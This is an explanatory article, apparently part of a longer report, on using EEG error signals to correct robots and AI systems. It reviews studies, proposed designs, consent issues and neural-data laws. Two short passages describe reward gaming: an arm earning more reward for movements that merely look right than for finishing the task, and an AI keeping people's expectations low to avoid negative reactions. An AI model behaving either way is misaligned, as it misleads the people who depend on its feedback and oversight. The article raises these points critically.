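A closed loop can correct some of the decoder's mistakes. Suppose the person wants to drink, but a false alarm lowers the robot's belief in that goal from 0.6 to 0.27. The robot takes the cup to the guest, the person has a real RPE, and the decoder probably reports it. If it does, the belief goes back to 0.6 and the robot brings the cup back to the person. Even so, with these numbers, a robot that starts with the right goal has a one in four chance of switching to the wrong one at some point.

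This recovery depends on the person reacting to the new mistake as they did to earlier ones. A real person who has just watched the robot take away a cup it had correctly given them may be more surprised by the sudden switch than by the new destination, or may wonder what they did to cause it. If the decoder classifies their confusion as a method error, the robot will keep the wrong goal and look for a better way to carry the cup to the guest.

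People also learn how the system works. A user who notices that the robot changes course whenever they feel annoyed may try to stay calm, or may exaggerate their reactions to control it. Either would make their brain signals differ from those the decoder was trained on, which came from people who were only watching.

A live trial could use mismatched EEG as a control. Some participants would use an AI that responds to their own brain signals, and others would use one that responds to recordings from somebody else. Participants should not know which one they have. The researchers should also test a version with "wrong goal" and "wrong method" buttons, because people who can press buttons may not need the EEG.

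## Other systems that learn from brain reactions

Researchers were using brain reactions to correct machines well over a decade before NVA, and some groups have done it in real time. Nearly all their systems detect only that something seems wrong to the observer. Their results show how useful that signal can be on its own, and when an AI would also need to know what was wrong.

### Early experiments

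In 2010, *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* proposed taking a robot's reward from the EEG of someone watching it. For some tasks a programmer can't easily write down a reward, so a person would otherwise have to type one after each attempt.

A robot can also work out its goal from a series of such reactions. *Shared Control of a Robot Using EEG-Based Feedback Signals* (Iturrate et al., 2013) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer where the observer wanted the robot to go. In a grid world, the robot identified and reached the target using only error signals. Early tests with a real mobile robot were promising.

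The number of reactions this takes depends on the decoder. Researchers measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If a decoder chooses among *k* equally likely classes, is right with probability *p* and spreads its mistakes evenly, then the number of bits in each reaction is

log₂ *k* + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ [(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1)]

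A decoder that separates right moves from wrong ones with 80% accuracy provides about 0.28 bits of information per reaction. Picking one target out of 16 takes 4 bits, so the robot would need more than 14 reactions on average, even if every move were as informative as possible.

The method also works best if the observer objects only to moves away from the target. Suppose the target is on the right, but the robot steps left to go round a chair that the observer expected it to pass on the other side. The decoder reports an error, and the robot takes this as evidence that the target is on the left. NVA's designers want their system to avoid this mistake by recognising that the person was surprised by the route, not the destination.

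*Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* describes such systems as neuroadaptive technology. The computer adapts to a mental state that it infers from brain activity, without extra effort from the user. The paper puts typical single-trial accuracy between 65% and 95%. Zander and colleagues (2016) used the idea to let people control a cursor without deliberately giving commands.

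A year later, *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto et al., 2017) used live EEG to control a Baxter robot that had to choose between two objects. With only two objects, if one choice is wrong, the other must be right. The researchers neither trained nor screened their participants, so the results are a better guide to ordinary users than results from practised volunteers would be.

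In 2017, Su Kyoung Kim's group in Germany also used error signals as rewards. Its decoder detected errors live with a balanced accuracy of 91% as seven people watched a simulated robot. The group explains in *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG based reinforcement* (2020) that its approach lets a robot learn human gestures by interacting with a person.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) used more complex tasks. Five people watched an agent play three grid games, in which it moved a cursor to a target, caught falling eggs or found its way through a maze. The decoder's average AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen correct move, was 0.89 in the maze, 0.83 in the egg game and 0.77 in the cursor game. Guessing would give 0.5.

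At first, the agent used feedback on every move it made while learning, which required about 2,070 reactions per person in the maze. The researchers then had people watch 20 example games before training began, and used the recorded reactions to learn a reward function that could replace the observer. This required about 506 reactions, or less than 13 minutes at one move every 1.5 seconds. The agent learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without brain feedback.

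A decoder trained on the egg game still had an AUC of 0.81 in the maze, while one trained on the cursor game had an AUC of only 0.69. Error signals seem to carry over to a new task, but how well depends on the original task. The decoder was also more accurate when the agent moved to a wrong square (77%) than when it wrongly stayed where it was (72%). Some mistakes may produce clearer reactions than others, and if goal and method errors differ in this way, NVA will miss more of one than the other.

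### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have used EEG with simulated robots, simulated cars and image generators. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* concerns a robot arm that must move an object past obstacles. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a car to avoid collisions. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used viewers' brain signals to decide whether an image generator should try again. *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* examines when a robot should use an EEG-based prediction.

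The table gives one main result from each.

| Task | People | Brain signal | Decoder | Without EEG | With EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an object with a simulated arm | 12 | Recorded | Accuracy not given | 22% success | 37% success |
| Driving behind a car that brakes suddenly | 20 | Predicted from camera images | 82% accuracy | Score of 16 out of 100 | Score of 79 |
| Generating images with GPT-4o | 10 for training, 5 for testing | Live | 81% accuracy | 65% satisfactory | 92% satisfactory |
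| Detecting a robot's mistakes | 12 | Recorded | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.49 | AUC 0.77 |

#### The robot arm

For each movement, the arm received the task reward plus a weight times 0.5 − *p*, where *p* is the decoder's estimate of how likely an observer was to see a mistake. If *p* is 0.8 and the weight is 0.3, the arm's reward falls by 0.09. The signal doesn't show what was wrong with the movement. At the best weight, 0.3, brain feedback sped up learning with nearly all of the 12 participants' decoders.

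The researchers attribute the poorer results at higher weights to noise in the brain signal and to excessive caution. Under the formula, the arm could also get more reward for movements that look right than for finishing the task. With a weight of 0.5, a movement that looks acceptable, with *p* at 0.2, gets a reward of 0.15. Over 100 steps this totals 15, which might exceed the task reward.

Nobody watched this arm while it learned. The EEG came from a public dataset of people who had watched a different robot, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers matched those reactions to the arm's movements. If they picked a reaction to a mistake whenever the simulator registered a mistake, the experiment tested whether the arm could learn from noisy feedback, but not how people react to an arm that is still learning.

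#### The simulated car

Zhuang and colleagues recorded people driving in virtual reality behind a car that braked without warning. They recruited 32 people and excluded 12 who had motion sickness or did not engage enough with the task. In some sessions the participants braked themselves, and in others an AI controlled the speed while they only steered. The brain response between 300 and 500 milliseconds was much stronger when they had to brake.

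This may be a problem for NVA, because the people in its recordings only watched. But part of the difference could come from preparing to press the brake pedal, so the experiment doesn't show how much weaker a spectator's judgement of the AI would be.

The researchers then trained a small network to predict from camera images whether a scene would produce a strong brain response. During training, the AI lost reward in scenes where the network predicted one. This required no further EEG recordings, which makes the method much easier to scale up. But the drivers were reacting to another car, not judging the AI, so the signal marked a surprising or demanding moment and did not show that the AI had made a mistake.

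The car in the braking task scored 79 with this signal, compared with 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 66 for a version that learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips. The results varied a lot between the five training runs. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the 13-point lead over the version with human choices has a standard error of about 22 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is much less likely to be. In a second task, turning left across traffic, the scores were 57, 45 and 49 in the same order, and neither lead is clear.

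None of the comparison methods used a simpler warning signal, such as a network trained to detect that the car ahead was braking. Such a network might provide much of the same benefit without brain data.

#### Image generation

Zhang and colleagues' system comes closest to the live test that NVA lacks. Ten people viewed images with the requests that had produced them, and rated each image as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A decoder trained on their EEG reached 81% accuracy, but the researchers had first discarded images that a participant rated inconsistently, so the figure applies to fairly clear judgements.

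Five people then tested the decoder with seven image generators. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a multimodal AI model compared the image with the request to infer the reason, which the brain signal didn't show, and rewrote the prompt. The generator then tried again, up to five times. The share of images that participants found satisfactory rose for all seven generators, for example from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL and from 58% to 95% with Doubao-seedream-4-0.

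The study didn't test prompt rewriting without EEG, so it's hard to tell how much the brain signal contributed. Suppose each GPT-4o image independently had a 65% chance of satisfying the viewer, and rewriting the prompt made no difference. A decoder with 80% accuracy, choosing among up to six images in turn, would end with a satisfactory one about 88% of the time. This is close to the reported 92%, so the brain signal could explain most of the gain. But if rewriting improves the images, a system that always rewrote the prompt five times might do just as well without EEG.

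The decoder also learned from EEG recorded between 2.3 and 0.3 seconds before participants pressed a button to give their rating. The researchers intend the system for people with speech or motor impairments, such as those caused by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Someone who can't press a button would need another way to mark which part of the EEG to use.

#### When to ignore the EEG

The method in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* makes one prediction without EEG and another with it, then chooses between them. The researchers tested it on recordings from three experiments. In two of them, with 16 and 12 people, the method had to predict whether a robot had made a mistake. In the third, with 11 people, it had to predict whether the person or the robot would act next.

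Adding EEG raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.83 in the experiment with 16 people and from 0.49 to 0.77 in the one with 12. The second improvement was easier because the system did no better than chance without EEG. These recordings come from the same public dataset as those in the robot-arm study. EEG raised the AUC for predicting who would act next only from 0.86 to 0.87, which was not a significant gain.

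These averages include many cases in which EEG did not help. The researchers measured each prediction's loss as the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a robot has made a mistake and the system gives this a probability of 0.6 without EEG, the loss is 0.16. The loss falls to 0.04 if EEG raises the probability to 0.8, but rises to 0.49 if EEG lowers it to 0.3. Adding EEG failed to improve the prediction in 31% of cases with 16 people, 29% with 12 people and 44% in the experiment on who would act next.

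A robot has to estimate whether EEG will help before the outcome is available. The method estimates this from the confidence of the two predictions, how much they disagree and the quality of the recording. When it could use EEG for only 40% of decisions, it kept 69% of the total benefit in the experiment with 16 people and 87% in the one with 12. Its gain in predicting who would act next was about 3.5 times that of a system that always used EEG, although both gains were tiny.

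EEG added little in another test, where the system had to recognise when people were about to hand an object to a robot and could also track their gaze and hand movements. The method used the EEG-based prediction in only 18 of 880 cases, and accuracy did not change. EEG would probably add little to NVA, too, once the person began to pass the cup to the guest. It was more useful on EgoBrain, a dataset of EEG and first-person video that Microsoft's Wang, Han and Li helped to create. The method used the EEG-based prediction for 53% of those clips and reduced the average loss by 12%.

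All these tests used stored data. The method also makes its choice after processing the EEG, so it can prevent some bad predictions, but people still have to wear the cap.

### Buttons, speech and brain signals

Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, distinguish three kinds of feedback that tell an AI how well it is doing. People can give explicit feedback by pressing a button or saying something simple, and implicit feedback through facial expressions, body language or tone of voice. Intrinsic feedback comes from biological signals such as EEG, which researchers in NVA's field often also call implicit.

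Xu and colleagues compared EEG with key presses. They asked online workers to watch an agent in a maze and press one key after each correct move and another after each wrong one. When the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, the workers correctly marked 74% of the correct moves and 53% of the wrong ones, even after the researchers removed people who responded to fewer than half the moves. When it moved every half second, the figures fell to 56% and 22%. The EEG decoder recognised about 70% of correct moves and 73% of wrong ones.

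Xu and colleagues concluded that EEG was more accurate, faster and more comfortable. However, their accuracy result compares anonymous online workers with laboratory volunteers, who probably paid closer attention. The workers also had to press a key after every move. Since 80% of the moves were correct, pressing a key only for wrong moves would have required a fifth as many presses.

On the reported figures, key presses were faster than the EEG decoder. At the slowest pace, workers took an average of 0.36 seconds to mark a correct move and 0.54 seconds to mark a wrong one, while the decoder needed a 0.8-second recording. The workers rated the task's comfort at 5.4 out of 7 at the slowest pace and 3.9 at the fastest, but Xu and colleagues report no such rating from the people who wore the EEG cap.

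Brain data can take as long to collect as deliberate feedback. In Zhuang and colleagues' driving study, three people made 2,000 choices between pairs of clips in about 10 hours. For the EEG recordings in the braking task, each of the 20 participants drove for four sessions of about six minutes, which adds up to about eight hours. That total excludes the time spent fitting caps and the sessions of the 12 people whose data the researchers did not use.

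A deliberate correction can also provide much more information than a brain reaction. If a robot understands the sentence "It's for my guest", a person can pick one goal out of 16 in about two seconds. The 80% decoder would need more than 14 reactions to identify the same goal, or about half a minute at one reaction every two seconds. A person can also name a goal that isn't on the robot's list.

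Brain signals have the advantage when an AI needs feedback on many small actions. Xu's participants provided 506 reactions in 13 minutes just by watching, and few people would want to give that many spoken corrections. They did have to keep watching, because a person who looks away stops reacting to the AI's mistakes, and the AI could misread this as approval. Even a slow and noisy signal could be useful for someone who can't speak or press a button.

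### What NVA adds

None of these systems uses a single reaction to distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong method. Iturrate's robot needs a series of reactions to find the goal, and Zhang's image system relies on another AI to work out what went wrong. NVA could therefore get more information from each reaction. By the formula above, at 80% accuracy, a decoder with four equally likely classes would provide 0.96 bits per reaction, more than three times as much as a decoder that only separates right from wrong.

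Four classes are harder to tell apart, so NVA may well be less accurate. But the four-class decoder would need to be right only about 54% of the time to match the 0.28 bits from the simpler decoder, so lower accuracy wouldn't necessarily make NVA useless. This calculation assumes that the decoder spreads its mistakes evenly, so it doesn't apply if the decoder mainly confuses goal errors with method errors.

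The simpler systems have better evidence that they work with people. Salazar-Gomez and Zhang both tested theirs live, while NVA's reported gains come from simulations. The success of those live tests suggests that a live version of NVA is feasible, but not that people's brain reactions would reliably show whether the AI's goal or its method was wrong.

### Proposals for larger models and humanoid robots

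Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using brain data to train foundation models, including the language models behind chatbots. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments. Companies already train these models on people's ratings of their answers, and Donoso suggests recording the raters' brain activity at the same time. The model would then maximise the average of

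*r* + α*B* − β log(π/π₀)

Here *r* is a score based on the ratings, *B* is a brain signal related to how much the person values the answer, and α sets how much that signal counts. The last term, with weight β, penalizes the new policy π for moving too far from the original policy π₀. If two answers both score 0.7, but *B* is 0.5 for one and 0.1 for the other, an α of 0.2 would break the tie by raising their totals to 0.80 and 0.72.

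Most answers would have no brain recording, so another model would have to predict *B*, much as Zhuang and colleagues predicted brain responses from images. Donoso expects that adding EEG to a rating session would cost little, and argues that brain data is worth using when it is cheaper than behavioural data or when behaviour can't reveal the same information. Brain data can't be cheaper here, because it is collected in addition to the ratings. The case for using it therefore depends on whether the brain signal contains information that people can't or don't express in their ratings. Several of the regions Donoso wants to use, such as the ventral striatum, are too deep for EEG to measure well, and fMRI would require raters to lie still in a scanner.

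Donoso also suggests using brain signals to guide a model's reasoning. The model would continue a line of thought while signals from human reasoners indicated confidence in it, and switch to another when they did not. But people can work on a hard problem for days, while brain recordings cover much shorter periods. It isn't known whether signals recorded during short puzzles would help with long problems.

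In *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots* (2026), Donoso applies the idea to robots that learn by copying people. The robot would give each demonstrated action a weight of

1 − σ(*B*)

where *B* measures the demonstrator's uncertainty and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. An action with a *B* of −2 would have a weight of 0.88, and one with a *B* of 2 would have a weight of 0.12. The robot would therefore learn mostly from actions that the person felt sure about.

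A second formula increases the weight of an action when its outcome surprised the demonstrator, because the robot may learn more from rare events. NVA uses surprise in almost the opposite way, as a sign that the AI should stop acting as it did. Both uses can make sense because the demonstrator is surprised by the result of their own action, while the person using NVA is surprised by the AI's behaviour. But a robot that learned from both kinds of recording would need to identify whose action caused the surprise.

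Donoso has not tested either formula. The paper recommends comparing the brain signals with measures of uncertainty that are easier to collect, such as reaction times, pauses and corrective movements, and with people's own reports of how confident they were.

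## What a brain reaction leaves out, and who may read it

Much of what a person wants never shows up in a brain reaction to an AI's behaviour. NVA also reads involuntary responses, which raises questions of consent that don't arise with a button or a spoken command.

### How far "value alignment" fits

NVA fits the narrow sense of "value alignment" common in robotics, where Fisac and colleagues, for example, want a robot to infer its user's objectives. Research on language models tends to use the term more broadly. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats human values as stable norms that guide people's judgements and actions across situations, and uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security and benevolence. A brain reaction to a misdirected cup reveals very little about such values.

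*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a research review, describes alignment as a continuing process between people and AI systems that information such as emotion could help. NVA might contribute by catching misunderstandings early. But the review finds that researchers don't yet understand how continuing interaction affects alignment. NVA's simulations can't show this either, because no real person's wishes could change in them in response to the AI.

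### First reactions and considered wishes

Within a second, a person's brain reacts to how an event compares with what they expected. When they think it over, they can also consider facts they learn later, other people's interests and their own long-term plans. The quick reaction and the considered judgement often agree. For example, someone who wanted a drink and watches it go back to the kitchen will probably still object after thinking about it.

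A person's brain reaction can differ from what they would want if they had the AI's information. Suppose a robot takes away a person's cup because it has detected a crack. The person is disappointed, the decoder reports a goal error, and the robot brings back the cracked cup. If the robot had explained the crack first, the person would have thanked it.

People also don't react to errors they haven't noticed. If a robot brings the wrong tablet and it looks just like the right one, the person's brain produces no prediction error when it matters. The reaction may come hours later, when the person feels ill, and by then the robot may be doing a different task.

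Other wishes are unpleasant to carry out. Someone recovering from an injury might ask a robot to remind them to exercise every evening. If a reminder lowers the situation's value from 0.5 to 0.2, the RPE is −0.3. In theory the value should include the future benefit of exercising, but values that come from habit may leave it out. A robot that interpreted the reaction as a goal error would stop giving the reminders the person had asked for.

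Reactions are a poor guide to how well the AI is doing overall, too. If a robot delivers a drink worth 1 in a fraction *q* of its attempts, the person's expectation gradually settles near *q*. The average RPE is then

*q* − *q* = 0

whether the robot always succeeds or succeeds half the time. The less reliable robot still causes disappointments, but its successes are pleasant surprises that balance them. An AI that learned to avoid bad reactions could even do so by keeping people's expectations low.

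A robot can use brain reactions to decide when to ask the person, instead of relying on them alone. If the odds that its goal is wrong start at 1 to 1, an error report that is four times as likely when the goal is wrong raises them to 4 to 1. The robot pauses and asks, and the person tells it to carry on. If people say this 20 times as often when the goal is right, the odds fall to 1 to 5, and the robot continues. People rarely comment on every small mistake, so a signal that prompts the right question could be valuable even if it is often wrong.

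The case is stronger for people who have difficulty speaking or moving. In *When Noticing Is Not a Command*, a proposal for cleaning robots that use EEG, Nguyen and Mayer (2026) point out that even a light confirmation can take such a person real physical or mental effort. But the system needs to check its readings more carefully for these users, because they have the fewest ways to correct it.

### The Midas touch problem

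Designers of hands-free interfaces call it the "Midas touch" when a system takes a passing look or thought as a command, after the king in Greek myth whose touch turned everything to gold, including his food. Nguyen and Mayer give the example of a person who notices a spill while resting or entertaining guests and doesn't want a robot to start cleaning. They argue that most systems using implicit brain signals don't distinguish noticing something from giving permission to act on it.

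NVA's AI is already acting, so a passing reaction could wrongly make it change what it is doing. If the doorbell rings just as the robot sets down the right cup, the person's surprise falls within the EEG segment the decoder examines, and the robot may take the cup away. A person may also be briefly disappointed but accept the result a second later.

Nguyen and Mayer would make the robot check before it acts. A first classifier uses EEG to estimate the probability that the person has noticed something that may need cleaning. If this exceeds a threshold α, the robot gives a quiet cue, such as a soft chime or a light, but doesn't start. A second classifier examines the EEG that follows the cue and chooses among "confirm", "veto" and "unsure". The robot cleans only if

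*p*(noticed) > α and *p*(confirm) > β

where β is a second threshold. In every other case, including hesitation, it does nothing.

In an invented example, a person notices ten messes a day and wants the robot to clean four of them. The first classifier detects 80% of the moments when the person notices a mess. If the robot treated every detection as a command, it would clean eight times a day on average, and 4.8 of those cleanings would be unwelcome. Adding a second classifier that recognises 80% of confirmations and mistakes 20% of other responses for confirmations would reduce this to about 3.5 cleanings a day, about one of them unwelcome. But the robot would miss 1.4 of the four messes the person wanted cleaned, compared with 0.8 before, and it would chime eight times a day.

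Nguyen and Mayer have not yet tested the design. In the study they propose, an experimenter would secretly control the robot while participants wearing EEG headsets watched the same mess in different situations, such as when alone or with guests. After each scene, participants would report whether they had wanted the robot to act. NVA's researchers could borrow this step, because it labels a recording by what the person wanted instead of what the AI did. Nguyen and Mayer acknowledge that EEG may not reliably separate noticing from permission, and that a cautious robot may sometimes help too late.

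Doing nothing is a sensible default for a cleaning robot, but a robot holding a hot drink over someone's lap can't just stop, and neither can a car in moving traffic. Their default would have to be whatever keeps people safest. The idea of a cue could still work in NVA. After a goal-error report, the robot might turn slightly towards the guest and hand over the cup only if the person didn't react badly to the turn. A stop button, a word or a deliberate glance should override any decoded reaction. KAIST's release does not describe a confirmation step or an override.

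### The uses KAIST proposes

KAIST suggests that NVA could help robots in homes and factories, self-driving cars, rehabilitation robots and educational AI. It can help only if someone wearing a sensor is watching the AI and can tell whether the AI is doing the right thing.

People want home robots mostly so that they don't have to supervise the work. Someone in the next room won't react when the robot throws away the wrong papers, and few people would wear an electrode cap all day in case it does. The cap would also record only the wearer's reactions, and a home usually has other people in it. Nguyen and Mayer count guests, carers and others in the household among those with a stake in the robot's behaviour.

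A factory looks more promising because a worker who assembles parts with a robot arm has to watch it, may already wear a helmet that could hold electrodes, and is trained to recognise a bad movement. But lifting and walking spoil EEG recordings. The employer also usually sets the goal, so the robot shouldn't switch products because a worker thinks, perhaps rightly, that the factory is making the wrong one. NVA would probably be more useful here for detecting method errors than goal errors.

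KAIST hopes self-driving cars could quickly reflect the driver's judgement. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 22 metres during a 0.8-second recording, so in an emergency it has to rely on its own sensors. Brain reactions might be better suited to slower decisions, such as how far back from a lorry a passenger likes to stay. But people will watch the road less as cars get better at driving themselves. Those who keep watching may be the nervous ones, and they may react badly to safe manoeuvres.

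Rehabilitation is the most convincing use. A patient exercising with a robotic arm watches it closely, a therapist can fit the cap, and the patient wears it only during the session. But a stroke can change the brain's responses, so a decoder trained on healthy volunteers may not work. Good exercises can also be tiring and frustrating, and a robot that stopped an exercise at every bad reaction would make the therapy more pleasant but less effective. A safer design would let the patient and therapist set the goal and use brain reactions only to adjust how the robot assists each movement.

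In education, the student is often least able to judge whether the AI is right. If a student believes that heavy objects always fall faster, a correct demonstration will produce a large prediction error. An AI tutor that treated this as its own mistake would withdraw the correct answer. The same reaction could help the tutor discover what the student misunderstands, but the tutor would need a different rule from NVA's.

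All these uses would be easier without an EEG cap. Microsoft's Yansen Wang hopes for earbud-like devices, which are realistic for some signals, since researchers have already recorded sleep rhythms and P300 responses with electrodes in or around the ear.

NVA's signals would be harder to record from the ears. Two electrodes in the same ear are so close together that they pick up almost the same voltage, leaving little difference to measure. Placing one in each ear increases the distance, but the FRN and frontal theta are strongest along the midline of the head and reach both ears about equally, so they mostly cancel when one ear's voltage is subtracted from the other's. An extra electrode on the forehead would help, but the device would no longer be just a pair of earbuds. Neither KAIST's release nor Kim Mi-jeong's report from the Seoul research day mentions a test of NVA with ear electrodes.

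### Consent to a reaction

Unlike pressing a button, being surprised is not a choice. Once someone has agreed to wear the sensor, their only sure way to keep a reaction private is to take the sensor off or switch it off. Their consent therefore has to cover reactions they can't foresee.

The recording may also reveal much more than a reaction to the AI. Microsoft's foundation model already screens EEG for seizures, and Wang's group studies how to detect concentration. If someone agrees to help a robot learn where to put a cup, others could later search that person's data for signs of epilepsy or inattention. dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) reports a United Nations warning that brain signals from a gaming headset or wellness gadget could one day be used as evidence against the wearer.

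A careful design would classify the EEG on the device, delete it immediately and keep only the correction. But a year of "wrong goal" labels from a factory would still show which workers disagreed with the company's robots, and when. Users also need a way to turn the sensor off and still use the robot. For someone who can't speak or move, carers would have to agree on a reliable stop signal beforehand, because a bad reaction to one of the robot's movements doesn't show that the person wants to withdraw consent altogether.

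### Which laws would cover an error signal?

Legal protection may depend on whether a company holds the EEG, a label such as "wrong goal" that it derived from the EEG, or a similar guess based on the person's face or voice.

Member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology on 12 November 2025. A UNESCO brochure refers to neural data and other data that can reveal mental states, so the recommendation could plausibly apply to both. According to Smedley (2025), it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or profile employees, calls for explicit consent, and advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people. This would count against using NVA in ordinary school lessons. However, the recommendation is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on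 neurotechnology ethics*).

#### State laws in the United States

Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws on neural data in summer 2026, and Delaware added a sixth in September. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions in the first four. The table applies all six laws to EEG that a company's home robot collects to detect its own mistakes.

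| State | In force from | Does the law cover the error signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Yes |
| Delaware | January 2027 | Yes, if the company has enough customers |
| Vermont | January 2028 | Yes, if the company has enough customers |
| California | January 2025 | Yes, but stricter rules apply only if the company infers characteristics of the person |
| Montana | October 2025 | Probably not, unless the company also handles genetic data |
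| Colorado | August 2024 | Only if the company uses it to identify the person |

Connecticut's law gives the clearest protection. It covers any information that comes from measuring the central nervous system, which should include both the EEG and the label. Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind* explains that companies of any size there need opt-in consent and must assess the effects of their data use every year.

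California's position is less clear. Someone's dislike of one robot movement may not count as a characteristic, but a profile of their preferences built up over months probably would. Montana's law seems to exclude NVA almost by accident, because legislators added brain data to a genetic privacy law and kept its narrow definition of covered organisations. Colorado's law would apply if a shared robot used brainwaves to recognise which family member was wearing the headset.

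Delaware's new rules are stronger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that a company will need consent to use sensitive data and will also have to show that the use is necessary and proportionate to its disclosed purpose. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* adds that inferences count as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive category. This makes it harder for a company to escape the law by deleting the EEG and keeping the label inferred from it.

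Vermont passed two laws covering neural data in 2026. One is a general privacy law. The other, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises a right to mental and neural data privacy and to protection from unauthorised access to one's brain activity. It also recognises a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology, which would suit NVA's users. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* notes that this second law doesn't define its key terms or give businesses specific duties.

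A camera could get around several of these laws. California excludes anything that a company infers from non-neural information, and Montana excludes pupil size, movement and breathing rate. If a robot guessed from a frown that its goal was wrong, neither law's provisions on neural data would apply, although the guess might be just as accurate. Victory objects to these exclusions on similar grounds. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, argues that protecting neural data is not enough, and The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) favours rules based on use. Such rules make good sense for NVA because the same signal could be used to move a cup, which is harmless, or to judge an employee, which is not.

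#### Work, school and medical care

Some privacy laws exclude people at work. Delaware's definition of a consumer generally leaves them out, so its consent rules mostly wouldn't cover a factory worker's error signals. California's law does cover employees, according to Mathews's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4States* (2025). Legislators proposed stricter rules in early 2026. As Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) described them that February, California's AB 1883 would stop employers from using workplace surveillance tools that collect neural data, and Illinois's SB 2994 would stop employers from requesting such data or making neurotechnology a condition of a job, with some exceptions. On a strict reading, either bill could block an NVA-controlled factory robot even if the workers liked it.

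The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory notes count surprise and satisfaction as emotions, but not pain or tiredness. NVA looks for something close to surprise and dissatisfaction, so a version for factories or classrooms could well be illegal. Its makers might argue that a prediction error is a judgement about the AI rather than an emotion. A system that kept a robot arm from injuring a worker would have a good claim to the safety exception, but an AI tutor that adapted to a pupil's reactions probably wouldn't. The ban doesn't cover home use, but the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and defines it to include inferring a person's intentions from biometric data, which may well describe a home version of NVA.

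Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, though the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. According to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), the federal health privacy law covers neural data from medical settings but not from most consumer devices. That law could therefore cover a patient's recordings from a rehabilitation robot at a hospital but not from a similar robot at home.

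A federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), would direct the FTC to study the problem. Inside Privacy reports that the bill defines neural data as information that neurotechnology obtains by measuring the nervous system, which would include NVA's EEG. But the bill would not itself give users a right to refuse or delete anything. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* lists it as still in committee, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Another proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could weaken existing protection. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that it would prevent states from passing stronger privacy laws.

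In South Korea, where KAIST developed NVA, the Personal Information Protection Act requires separate consent for sensitive information, which includes health information and bodily data used to identify someone. EEG that revealed epilepsy would probably count as health information, but a "wrong goal" label probably would not. Only the ordinary rules on personal information would then apply to the label, and only if the company could link it to a person. The Act also restricts sending personal information abroad. Microsoft's Dongsheng Li told Kim Mi-jeong that international partners have to take such restrictions into account when they work with EEG. The restrictions could limit how much data researchers in different countries can pool to train a better decoder.
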